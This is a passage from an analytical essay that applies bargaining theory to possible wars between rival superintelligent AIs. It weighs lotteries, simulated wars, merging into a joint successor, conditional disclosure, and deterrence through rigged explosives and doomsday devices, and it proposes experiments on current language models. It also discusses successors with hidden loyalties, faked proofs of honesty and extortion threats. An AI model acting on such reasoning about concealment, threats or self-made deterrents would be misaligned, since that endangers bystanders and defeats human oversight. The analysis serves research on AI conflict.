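The models may also have been repeating an argument from the human text they were trained on. That text includes many discussions of games like this one, and GPT-5 and Gemini used the textbook terms for this backward reasoning. Chupilkin warns against treating the models' recorded reasoning, which is generated text, as a reliable view of a hidden mental state.

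Public messages reduced war even though nothing enforced them. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise if both had kept to it. Neither agent had any hidden strength to lie about, so talk could help them coordinate.

### How to test the prediction on AI models

A better test would have two models divide 100 units and vary only the share that fighting destroys. Model B would offer model A some of the units. If A refused, a random draw would pick a winner, who would receive whatever the fight had not destroyed. The destroyed share could be 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.01 or zero. Neither side would buy arms, so a peaceful settlement would preserve all 100 units in every game.

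In the simplest version, both AI models would know the odds, and the bargaining model predicts no fighting if war would destroy any of the stakes. In another version, only A would know whether its chance of winning was 60 or 40 per cent. Two risk-neutral models should then never fight if war would destroy more than one-sixth of the stakes, and should fight half the time if it would destroy less. To test preventive war, the experimenter could let A's chance rise from 50 to 60 per cent before most of the units arrived. B should then attack at once if war would destroy less than one-eleventh of the stakes.

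The experimenter would also have to measure each model's attitude to risk with gambles of the same size, because a model could settle only out of caution, even when war would destroy just a small share of the prize. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 may be a useful pair to compare, because Claude Opus 5 was more cautious in Mikaelson and colleagues' results.

The units should also be useful to the models. They could be computing time for an assigned task in which each extra unit raises the score by the same amount, so a model trying to raise its score would have reason to value every unit equally. Describing the same payoffs as several different kinds of dispute would make it harder for the models to recognise a textbook problem. With 200 games at each destroyed share, the standard error on a fighting rate of 50 per cent would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the predicted jump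 from no fighting to fighting half the time.

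## Could the rivals settle by a lottery, a simulated war or a merger?

Some people who think about advanced AI argue that superintelligences would never fight, because they could settle anything a war would settle by less wasteful means. They could draw lots, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have in the war. They could simulate the war and accept the result, or fight a real war over 1 per cent of the prize and let the winner take the rest. They could also merge by building one successor that pursues a mixture of both their goals. A side that could do a lot of damage would get better terms without actually doing the damage.

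For risk-neutral rivals, a lottery, a simulated war or a merger saves no more than dividing the stakes does. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a lottery at those odds is worth as much to each side as a 60–40 split. Compared with war, the two sides together gain d, the share war would destroy, less whatever the method uses up.

These methods are useful only if they overcome an obstacle to simply dividing the stakes. A lottery might help when the stakes can only be divided into large pieces, a simulated or limited war when the rivals disagree about their odds of winning, and a merger when neither can trust the other's promises.

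### The loser of a draw can still fight

Suppose A and B draw lots for everything and A loses. A gets nothing if it honours the result, but its forces are intact and it could expect 0.54 from a war. As Clifton points out, the loser of a draw has no reason to concede unless something commits it to honour the result.

If B would honour a loss and A would not, the draw is much worse for B than an immediate war. B keeps the prize only if it wins both the draw and the war that follows, a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After the war's damage, that chance is worth 0.144 to B, compared with 0.36 from fighting at once.

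A lottery is self-enforcing only if it leaves the loser with at least as much as it would expect from war. In this example, A must end up with at least 0.54 and B with at least 0.36, so they can safely draw lots for only a tenth of the stakes. The share they can safely draw lots for is always d, the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy.

This limits how well a draw can settle a dispute over stakes that come in large pieces. In the earlier example of ten data centres, A had a 55 per cent chance of winning, war would destroy 4 per cent of the value, and the rivals could not agree on who should have the sixth. A fair draw for it would give A 5.5 data centres on average, but whoever lost the draw would then prefer war. Each side would accept losing only if war destroyed at least 11 per cent of the value.

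### Disarmament or a joint successor

The rivals could give up their forces before the draw, but they would have to do it in stages. Suppose their forces are equal, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined forces, and each expects half the stakes from the settlement. If A destroys some of its forces first, B could attack while A is weaker. B has no reason to attack as long as A destroys no more than a share 2d of its forces before B matches the cut.

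If d is 0.01, each cut can be 2 per cent, and the two sides need about 230 rounds to reduce their forces to a hundredth of the original size. If d is one in a million, they need about 2.3 million rounds. Machines might get through the rounds quickly, but a hidden reserve becomes more dangerous as the declared forces shrink.

Building a joint successor is a better way for the rivals to disarm. They would agree on a design, build the new AI at a site they both monitored, gradually transfer their forces and resources to it, and then shut themselves down. Clifton calls this a value handshake, in which the successor's goal is to follow the treaty. If either side attacked before the transfer was complete, the successor would use the forces it already had against that side.

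The table compares the two methods when each side declares 100 units of forces and the attacker has hidden one more.

| Share of declared forces each side has given up | Attacker's chance if both destroyed them | Attacker's chance if the successor holds them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 25.4% |
| 90% | 52.4% | 5.5% |
| 99% | 66.7% | 1.0% |

Near the end of ordinary disarmament, one hidden unit gives the attacker a two-thirds chance of winning, and only a d of at least 0.25 would deter the attack. If the rivals instead transfer their forces to a successor, attacking becomes less attractive as the transfer proceeds. It also doesn't matter much who goes first, because if A hands over some of its forces and B then attacks, B faces the same total as before.

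But B must be confident that the successor is neutral. Suppose B thinks there is a probability t that the successor secretly works for A, in which case B would get nothing. Merging is then worth (1 − p)(1 − t) to B, and war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d), so B will merge only if t is no greater than d. If war would destroy 1 per cent of the stakes, B must be at least 99 per cent sure that the successor is neutral.

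Sceptics doubt that a superintelligence could give such an assurance, because one able to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. Optimists answer that the rivals needn't trust each other's motives if both can inspect the work and cheating always leaves the cheater worse off. This is a good answer for forces and power stations, which both sides can watch, but it is less convincing for the successor's mind, where a hidden loyalty to A might have no visible effect until the transfer was over.

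### How would a successor combine two goals?

The obvious way to merge the rivals is to build a successor that pursues the sum of their two goals, weighted by bargaining strength. Suppose each side values all the stakes at 1, and the successor gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's 0.4.

If both goals are linear and the rivals want exactly the same resources, a successor that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 will devote everything to A's goal rather than split the resources 60–40. Each unit of resources adds 0.6 to the weighted total when used for A's goal and only 0.4 when used for B's. If the weights were equal, the successor would have no reason to prefer one division to another.

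The treaty could instead fix each side's share of the resources. Or the successor could draw lots, with A's chance of winning set at p, and pursue only the winner's goal. The draw would now be enforceable, because the loser would have no forces left.

A weighted sum works better when the rivals want different things. With equal weights, the successor would use each resource for the side that valued it more, as in the earlier trade of planets for stars.

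### Simulated wars

A simulation is useful when the rivals disagree about who would win, but it needs accurate information about both sides. If it relies on what they report about themselves, a weak side can claim to be strong, and the rivals are no closer to agreeing.

Checking the reports creates another problem, because the simulation's result can reveal that one side has a secret. Suppose A has the secret way into B's computers described earlier. If the simulation gives A better odds than B expected, B can infer that A knows something B doesn't. If B can still reject the result, it can look for the flaw, repair it and then offer A less. The two sides therefore have to sign a binding treaty before the simulation starts that sets a division for every possible result.

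If the rivals could verify the information and bind themselves to the treaty, they could keep the peace at any positive d. In the earlier example, A was equally likely to have a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of winning, and no procedure could get the chance of war below about 47 per cent with a d of 0.01. But if the simulation measures A's strength correctly, a strong A gets 0.6, a weak A gets 0.4, and B gets 0.5 on average, which is more than each would get by fighting.

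The earlier minimum no longer applies because a weak A can't imitate a strong one. Fey and Ramsay (2010) found a similar barrier in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. When agreements are voluntary, under fairly weak conditions, no form of crisis bargaining has an equilibrium in which costly war never happens.

The simulation doesn't have to be exact, because risk-neutral rivals don't mind random errors that are as likely to help them as to harm them. But A will refuse to take part if it expects the simulation to understate its chance of winning by more than pd, which is 0.6 percentage points when p is 0.6 and d is 0.01. Either side might easily expect an error that large if it thought it would invent tactics in a real war that the simulation would miss.

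### A small war instead of a large one

A real war over 1 per cent of the prize wouldn't require either side to describe its strength honestly, because each would have to demonstrate it. If the small war destroyed the same fraction of its stakes as a full war would, the rivals would avoid 99 per cent of the full war's damage.

But the result would decide who got everything, so each side would want to commit all its forces. In the Tullock contest, effort depends on what the winner gets, however small the battlefield is. The rivals would therefore need an enforceable limit on forces, and that limit could change each side's odds of winning. If B had a few excellent weapons and A had many ordinary ones, B would do better in a small war than in a large one.

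Both sides prefer the small war only if A's chance of winning it falls inside the bargaining range. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.01, that range is 0.594 to 0.604. If A's odds in the small war differed more than that from its odds in the full one, the rivals could adjust the terms to compensate, but they would have to know the size of the difference. If they agreed on both sets of odds, they wouldn't need to fight the small war at all.

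The rivals could also use small wars to estimate their odds in a full war, and then negotiate. But even if each small war were an independent test with the same odds as the full war, they would need about 2,500 of them to estimate those odds with a standard error of one percentage point.

### Revealing strength under a commitment

A strong side that can prove its strength has a reason to do so. Its rival will then take silence as a sign of weakness, so a moderately strong side will want to prove its strength too. Economists call this unravelling, and under some conditions it continues until every side's strength is known. It can fail if proving strength takes a lot of resources or reveals other information.

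DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give an example of the second kind in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Two countries are close to war over a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army, or which of two places is the second's weak point. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose more from one on the other place, so it won't guess. If it sends inspectors to assess the army, they will also find the weak point.

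The second country may therefore refuse the inspection even when its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and war follows whenever the army is in fact strong. Such a refusal is more likely when d is low, because peace then preserves little. If the second country would lose 0.005 of the stakes from war and 0.05 from a sneak attack, it would rather risk the war.

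DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure to solve this problem. Each side commits to reveal its private information only if the other has made a matching commitment to reveal its own, accept the agreed settlement and not exploit what it learns. If one side departs from the plan, the other tells it nothing and punishes it.

They prove that the rivals can then reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided it gives each side at least as much as it could secure while being punished. At least one such outcome is efficient, so there is always an equilibrium without a costly war. The result holds however small d is, unlike Bester and Wärneryd's, which applies when neither side can verify the other's strength. But there may be many efficient equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the rivals would choose or whether they would choose the same one.

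The rivals would also need a way to inspect each other without giving away their secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code but could send out only what the commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. No mediator would need to know either side's secrets, but both sides would have to trust the box.

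If the rivals commit through programs that each check whether the other will cooperate before acting, the programs may never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by giving each program a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit this to gain up to about 2ε times the largest possible payoff.

When d is 0.01, two equal rivals each gain only 0.005 from peace. To keep the possible gain from cheating below that, ε must be no more than about 0.0025. The programs stop checking each other only when two random draws in a row fall below ε, which would take roughly 160,000 layers of checking on average. A smaller saving from peace requires a smaller ε, and halving ε roughly quadruples the number of layers. Other designs might need less computation.

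DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and the power to commit that the theorem assumes. They add that AIs from different developers might be unable to read each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. It is unclear how far these problems would apply to superintelligences, which might be able to redesign themselves to be easier to read.

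### Too early, or too complex

Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fail to use such methods, two of which apply mainly to the early stages of advanced AI. One is that making themselves transparent could take more time than they can spare. In an earlier example, one side doubled its strength in a month while the other grew by 90 per cent. If B were the slower side because it was working on a transparent successor, its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 48.7 per cent in the first month. With a d of 0.01, that loss would be more than twice B's equal share of the saving from peace.

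Both sides could build the machinery for making commitments and fall behind by the same amount, but each would be better off if only the other built it, so they would first need a commitment to start building.

AIs might also become able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival's mind or design a successor. Until they can, they would be little better than humans at proving their strength or keeping promises. This concern is serious for the first powerful AIs but much less so for two mature superintelligences.

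The remaining reason, computational limits, could apply at any stage. Even if the rivals had enough computing power to run the simulations described earlier, each might still be unable to check that the other had disclosed everything.

Partial progress could even make things worse. Clifton notes that more credible commitments could encourage AIs to make more threats, some of which they would then have to carry out.

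### Incompatible commitments

Even with better ways to prove their strength and keep their promises, both rivals could still commit to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

Suppose A and B are equally strong and each can be firm or soft. If only one is firm, it gets a little more than half the stakes. If both are soft, they split the stakes equally, and if both are firm, they fight. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, assuming war would destroy a fifth of the stakes.

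| | B is firm | B is soft |
|---|---|---|
| A is firm | 0.40, 0.40 (war) | 0.55, 0.45 |
| A is soft | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 |

This is a game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each side is firm half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time. If a firm side's extra gain stays in proportion to d, as it must when the bargaining range shrinks, the chance of war is 25 per cent at every positive d, so a smaller saving from peace doesn't change it.

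The rivals might be unable to agree on an equal split in advance. If each expects the other to give way, each expects 0.55 and will turn down 0.50. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) try to solve this problem in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original game. The rivals can therefore accept it without agreeing about who would have given way.

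Replacing the war with an equal split might not work. Each side could then stand firm without risking war, so a side that had expected its rival to give way could object. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by raising the payoffs while keeping the pattern of incentives the same. In one version, the players sell an outsider a claim whose value depends on how the game turns out.

In the example, A and B could agree that if both are firm, they won't fight and each will keep only the 0.40 it would have expected from war. The outsider then gets the 0.20 that the war would have destroyed. If the outsider thinks this has a 25 per cent chance of happening, it will pay up to 0.05 for the claim in advance. If A and B split the full 0.05 equally, every payoff in the table rises by 0.025, so neither has any reason to play differently.

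Without an outsider, the two sides couldn't safely improve this game in the same way, because every settlement already uses all of the stakes. They could if settlements left some value unused. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which one player has an extra option that would produce more total value but that it would never choose for itself. The players use the extra value to move every payoff halfway towards 5, so each loses 2 instead of 9 in a clash.

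*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another method, called renegotiation. Each side's program makes its usual demand, and the programs switch to a better outcome only if the demands would have led to a clash. Clifton suggests a similar method, in which a clash between one set of commitments leads to a new round of bargaining at a higher level. That round could fail too, but each extra round would reduce the chance that the rivals fight.

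Surrogate goals are a special case meant for threats. A developer builds an AI to care about a harmless event, such as a rival simulating clouds, as much as about a real harm. A rival can then threaten the harmless event instead, and little is lost if it carries out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that the rival must believe the AI has the new goal, but that nobody has to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. The method seems less useful when a rival attacks to take resources, since a harmless substitute would give it nothing to take.

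### Would a small saving be worth the trouble?

Replacing a war gains the rivals at most d in total. In the Chicken example, the gain averages only d/4, because the rivals would have fought only a quarter of the time. Whether this gain is enough depends partly on why d is small.

The cost of a substitute for war, like the cost of negotiating, matters mainly when the war would destroy little. A $2 billion secure box or joint successor would not be worth building to avoid a single war that would destroy $1 billion, although the rivals might build it if they expected to use it again.

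If d is small because the stakes are enormous, betrayal is the greater worry, because the loss from it grows with the stakes. If the only harm from war were a thousand-year delay in expansion, B would merge only if it thought the chance of a hidden loyalty to A was at most about two in ten million.

A merger would also save the resources needed to maintain an armed peace, because a successor that held all the forces would have nobody left to deter. If building the successor took almost no resources, merging would be better even for rivals who preferred a war that consumed and destroyed little to an armed peace.

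Less destructive ways to settle disputes might also encourage more of them. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2014) treats the danger of war as a punishment for starting a dispute. In its model, support for unmediated peace talks makes peace more likely for any given level of arms, but it also encourages both sides to arm and make more demands, which leads to more conflict overall. Superintelligences that expected to merge on terms based on their strength would have a similar reason to build up their forces first, unless they merged before they had time to do so.

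The argument that superintelligences would never fight is correct if they can verify each other's strength, enforce a bargain and avoid incompatible demands at a total cost and risk below d. Sceptics suspect that rivals who know too little about each other to agree on a division may also know too little to agree on an inspection. Conditional disclosure is a good answer in theory, because each side can reveal information only if the other does too. In practice, both sides would need to trust the procedure more if peace saved them less.

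A small d weakens the incentive to build these methods, mainly by making the rivals less willing to accept a small risk of betrayal. A successor that each side was 99 per cent sure it could trust would be good enough to replace a war that destroyed a tenth of the stakes, but not one that destroyed a thousandth. It would also be just good enough for patient rivals who thought a war had a 1 per cent chance of leaving neither able to expand.

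## Could the rivals keep the peace by making war more destructive?

If peace is fragile because war would destroy too little, the rivals could deliberately make war more destructive. For example, a rival that fears an attack could rig its data centres with explosives and make sure that everyone knows. An attacker would then have less to win, and so more reason to settle.

Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 per cent of the stakes. Both sides would then accept any share for A between 0.594 and 0.604. If the rivals install charges that would destroy about half of whatever the fighting left, the range widens to between 0.30 and 0.80, or from 1 per cent of the stakes to half. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning could then add up to as much as 2, rather than about 1.01, and still leave room for a deal, so the rivals can settle even if each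 is certain of victory.

They may not need that much. Offsetting an excess of ε requires a d of at least ε/(1 + ε). If A's chance of winning is about to rise by ten percentage points, a d of 1/11 is enough. The rivals could raise d to that level with charges that would destroy 8 per cent of whatever survived the fighting.

Nuclear strategists had similar ideas. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) credits Bernard Brodie with the point that an exceptionally dirty bomb might be useful for deterring a war but not for fighting one. Schelling compares the nuclear balance of terror to the ancient custom of exchanging hostages, in which each side left something it valued in the other's power.

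### Who gains from the power to destroy?

The charges can threaten one side more than the other. Suppose fighting itself destroys nothing, but B can ruin half of what A would win. A's certainty equivalent then falls from p to p/2 (from 0.60 to 0.30), while B's stays at 0.40. The table compares this case with the others.

| Who can ruin half of the other's winnings | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Range for A's share | A's share at the midpoint |
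|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 only | 0.60 |
| Only B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Only A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.55 |

When only B has this power, every new settlement is worse for A than the old one. B could get only 0.40 before, but can now demand up to 0.70. B gains this advantage even if it would use the charges only in self-defence, because A now expects less from a war.

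Some people who expect superintelligences to merge accept this consequence. They argue that if a paperclip maximiser had a button that could ruin half of what its rival values, the merged AI would give more weight to paperclips and less to the rival's goals, even though nobody would press the button.

Even when both sides have the same power to destroy, the weaker one tends to gain. A is more likely to win, so it loses more from damage to the prize, and the midpoint of the range falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, the midpoint would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. A might therefore attack before the charges were ready. To avoid this, the rivals could agree on a 60–40 division before installing the charges. That division lies inside the new range, so neither side would gain by attacking to change it. B might still try to reopen the talks by threatening war, but war would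 be worth only 0.20 to it.

Each of two evenly matched rivals has a reason to build such a device, whatever the other does. If they settle at the midpoint, a side with the only device gets 0.625 of the stakes. If both have one, they return to an equal split but now share the risk of an accident.

### Threats that go beyond the prize

B could have the power to destroy even without a war. In an example from Forethought, Alice wants resources from Bob, who cares about animals. Alice doesn't, so she commits to mistreating a large number of them unless he gives her the resources. Whatever Bob decides, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

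In the basic model, A's worst outcome is ending up with nothing. But if B would use a victory to create something A hates, A's worst outcome could be worth −2 to it, on a scale where all the stakes are worth 1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 to A, so A would hand over everything to avoid it. A rival that wants only paperclips is less exposed to such threats, because no outcome is worse for it than having no paperclips.

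Forethought points out that victims of extortion could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. Parties with good values might also be less willing to make threats. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that some groups could modify or bind themselves so that others would believe their threats. Forethought doubts that every side would agree to a law against extortion or that such a law would last.

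A potential victim can also make itself a poor target. Schelling gives the example of England, which once made it a serious crime to buy off pirates on its coast. If pirates know that a town can't pay, they have less reason to threaten it. But the victim has to show that it won't give in before the other side commits to the threat. If A binds itself to refuse and B binds itself to carry out its threat, each without knowing what the other has done, B may have to follow through.

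### Would a defeated side burn the prize?

Suppose B has lost the war and A is about to take B's data centres. B wants only resources, and it would neither gain nor lose any by blowing up the data centres, so in the basic model it is indifferent. A could prevent the destruction by offering B a small share of the stakes, since B would rather have a hundredth of them than nothing.

B might hold out for more. If they split the difference, A gives B a quarter of the stakes in return for not setting off the charges. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to A and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 to B. These values add up to 1 because nothing is destroyed, so the bargaining range is again a single point. If B would accept such a deal after a defeat, the charges increase B's share but don't make peace better than war.

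The charges widen the range only if they would go off. Schelling observes that a person who visibly carries explosives may deter an assault more effectively by giving up control over them. Once a threat of mutual harm has failed, both sides want to cancel it, so he recommends tying the threat to visible acts and leaving as little room for judgement as possible. A and B might choose forced entry into a data centre as the trigger rather than intent to attack, which they could argue about endlessly.

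People often carry out threats that hurt them too, in order to protect their reputation, but a side that has lost everything has no future dealings in which its reputation would matter. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. B could destroy one data centre for every one that A seized, and destroying the first few would show that it was willing to destroy the rest. This might work in a slow war, but it would not stop an attacker that could seize all the data centres at once.

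B could also make A's own attack do the damage. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture on deterrence, describes how American troops in Western Europe served a similar purpose in the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have had to destroy them, and the United States would then have been almost certain to fight. B could likewise place its weapons and most important computers among the assets that A wanted. *Fireside Friday* (2020), a blog post that discusses attacks on planets from orbit, argues that an attacker who wants a planet's resources can't use its full firepower, and that defenders can plan for this.

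This method is more credible than most because B would not have to promise anything. But it would not deter a rival that mainly wanted to eliminate B, or one that could take over the computers without bombs.

A doomsday machine removes the decision from both sides. Sandwichman writes in *Zero-Sum Foolery 2 of 4* that the term became widely known after Herman Kahn speculated about building one in his 1960 book on thermonuclear war. Two superintelligences might find it easier to inspect a system of sensors and explosives than to check a joint successor's mind for hidden loyalties.

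The machine would have to survive a first strike. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* quotes Schelling's argument that plans to prevent surprise attacks should first protect weapons rather than people. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of disabling charges meant to destroy half the stakes, the charges would destroy only a twentieth of the stakes on average.

Charges meant to keep the peace despite hidden strength can give a rival something new to hide, because a way to disarm them would also be worth keeping secret. B might offer A 0.35 of the stakes, thinking that A would accept anything above 0.30. If A knew how to disarm the charges, it could expect almost 0.60 from a war and would refuse.

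### Deterrence beyond Earth

Rivals who want Earth's industry can put half the stakes at risk by rigging data centres and power stations to blow up if war breaks out, but patient rivals who want the reachable universe can't destroy half its galaxies from the Solar System. To raise d to 0.5, they would need something like a device with an even chance of leaving neither side able to expand. Such a device would probably also endanger everyone on Earth.

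Once the rivals had settled different galaxies, they might not need such a device to keep the peace. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* argues that conquering a well-prepared galaxy would probably use more resources than the attacker could gain from what was left. The defender would spread its industry across moving habitats, treat anything on a predictable orbit as expendable, and keep weapons that could strike back after a surprise attack. An attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would aim its lasers at positions that were about five million years out of date by the time the beams arrived.

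By this argument, even a paperclip maximiser would end up with fewer paperclips if it invaded. Distance and dispersal protect the defender, so it doesn't need to threaten its own assets. But scattered computers communicate more slowly than a dense cluster. The defender's advantage is also much smaller between neighbouring solar systems, where targeting information is only years or centuries old.

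Branwen (2009) is more pessimistic in *Colder wars*. He argues that countries in space would be vulnerable to surprise attacks with asteroids, that a second strike would be impossible, and that the victim might not know whom to blame. But he has rival countries in mind, while the more optimistic argument is about mature civilisations spread across whole galaxies. Superintelligences that had only just left Earth might be closer to his case.

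An attacker that is hard to identify is a serious problem for a device that retaliates. Charges that ruin the prize work no matter who attacks, so a third party could set them off to weaken both rivals.

### Rarer wars, but worse ones

Schelling remarks that no threat is too large to deter an opponent, unless its size makes it hard to believe, because nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. But a device that carries out a threat automatically can go off by mistake. Baliga and Sjöström note that a faulty early warning system could lead a country to believe that a war had already begun and fire its missiles.

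Britain and France went to war after sending expeditions and building forts in the disputed Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. According to one historian, both governments meant only to claim the territory, but local decision makers acted in ways neither had foreseen. A device that responded automatically to such a clash would leave no time to sort out the misunderstanding.

The risk of accidents limits how large the charges should be. In the earlier example of a rival with hidden strength, war broke out half the time when d was 0.01, which destroyed 0.005 of the stakes on average. Charges that raised d to 0.5 would remove B's reason to risk a war, but the two sides together would gain only if the chance of an accident was below about 1 per cent. If the charges stayed in place for a thousand years, the risk could be no more than about one in 100,000 a year. Smaller charges that raised d to just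 over one-sixth would also prevent the war, and the rivals could then tolerate a 3 per cent chance of an accident.

B's own interest might lead it to accept far more danger. In that example B made the offers and expected 0.50 of the stakes without any charges. If d were 0.5, even a strong A would settle for 0.30, leaving B with 0.70. If the charges also had a 30 per cent chance of going off by accident in peacetime, B would have to offer A more to compensate for this risk, but would still expect about 0.55. B would therefore gain by installing the charges, even though they would destroy about 30 times as much, on average, as the wars they prevented.

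More destruction doesn't prevent every kind of war, either. In the earlier game of Chicken, the chance that both sides would stand firm was 25 per cent at every positive d, so raising d from 0.01 to 0.5 would increase the average loss from 0.0025 to 0.125 of the stakes.

Bystanders may care a great deal whether wars are frequent and small or rare and large, even when the rivals don't. A 50 per cent chance of losing 1 per cent of the stakes and a 1 per cent chance of losing half of them both mean an average loss of 0.5 per cent. The table shows each bystander's risk of death under different assumptions about who the wars would kill.

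| Effect on bystanders | 50% chance of losing 1% | 1% chance of losing half |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths are proportional to the damage | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Only the more destructive war kills, and it kills everyone | 0 | 1% |
| Either war kills everyone | 50% | 1% |

With eight billion bystanders, both cases in the top row average 40 million deaths. The less destructive case carries a 50 per cent chance of a war that kills 80 million people, while the more destructive one carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills four billion. Anyone especially worried about the collapse of civilisation would prefer the less destructive case, even though war is 50 times as likely.

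The middle row could describe rivals on Earth who would otherwise fight with cyberattacks that left farms and power grids working. The bottom row is more plausible for patient rivals, whose d may be tiny only because the loss of Earth hardly matters to them. In that case, people would be much safer with a deterrent, provided it made war that much rarer.

The rivals could also choose what the charges would destroy. Threatening to destroy specialised computers might deter an attack just as effectively as threatening power stations of equal value to the attacker, and people would still have electricity if the charges went off. A and B would have little reason of their own to prefer either target, so even slight concern for people, or a small payment from them, might be enough to make the rivals choose the computers.
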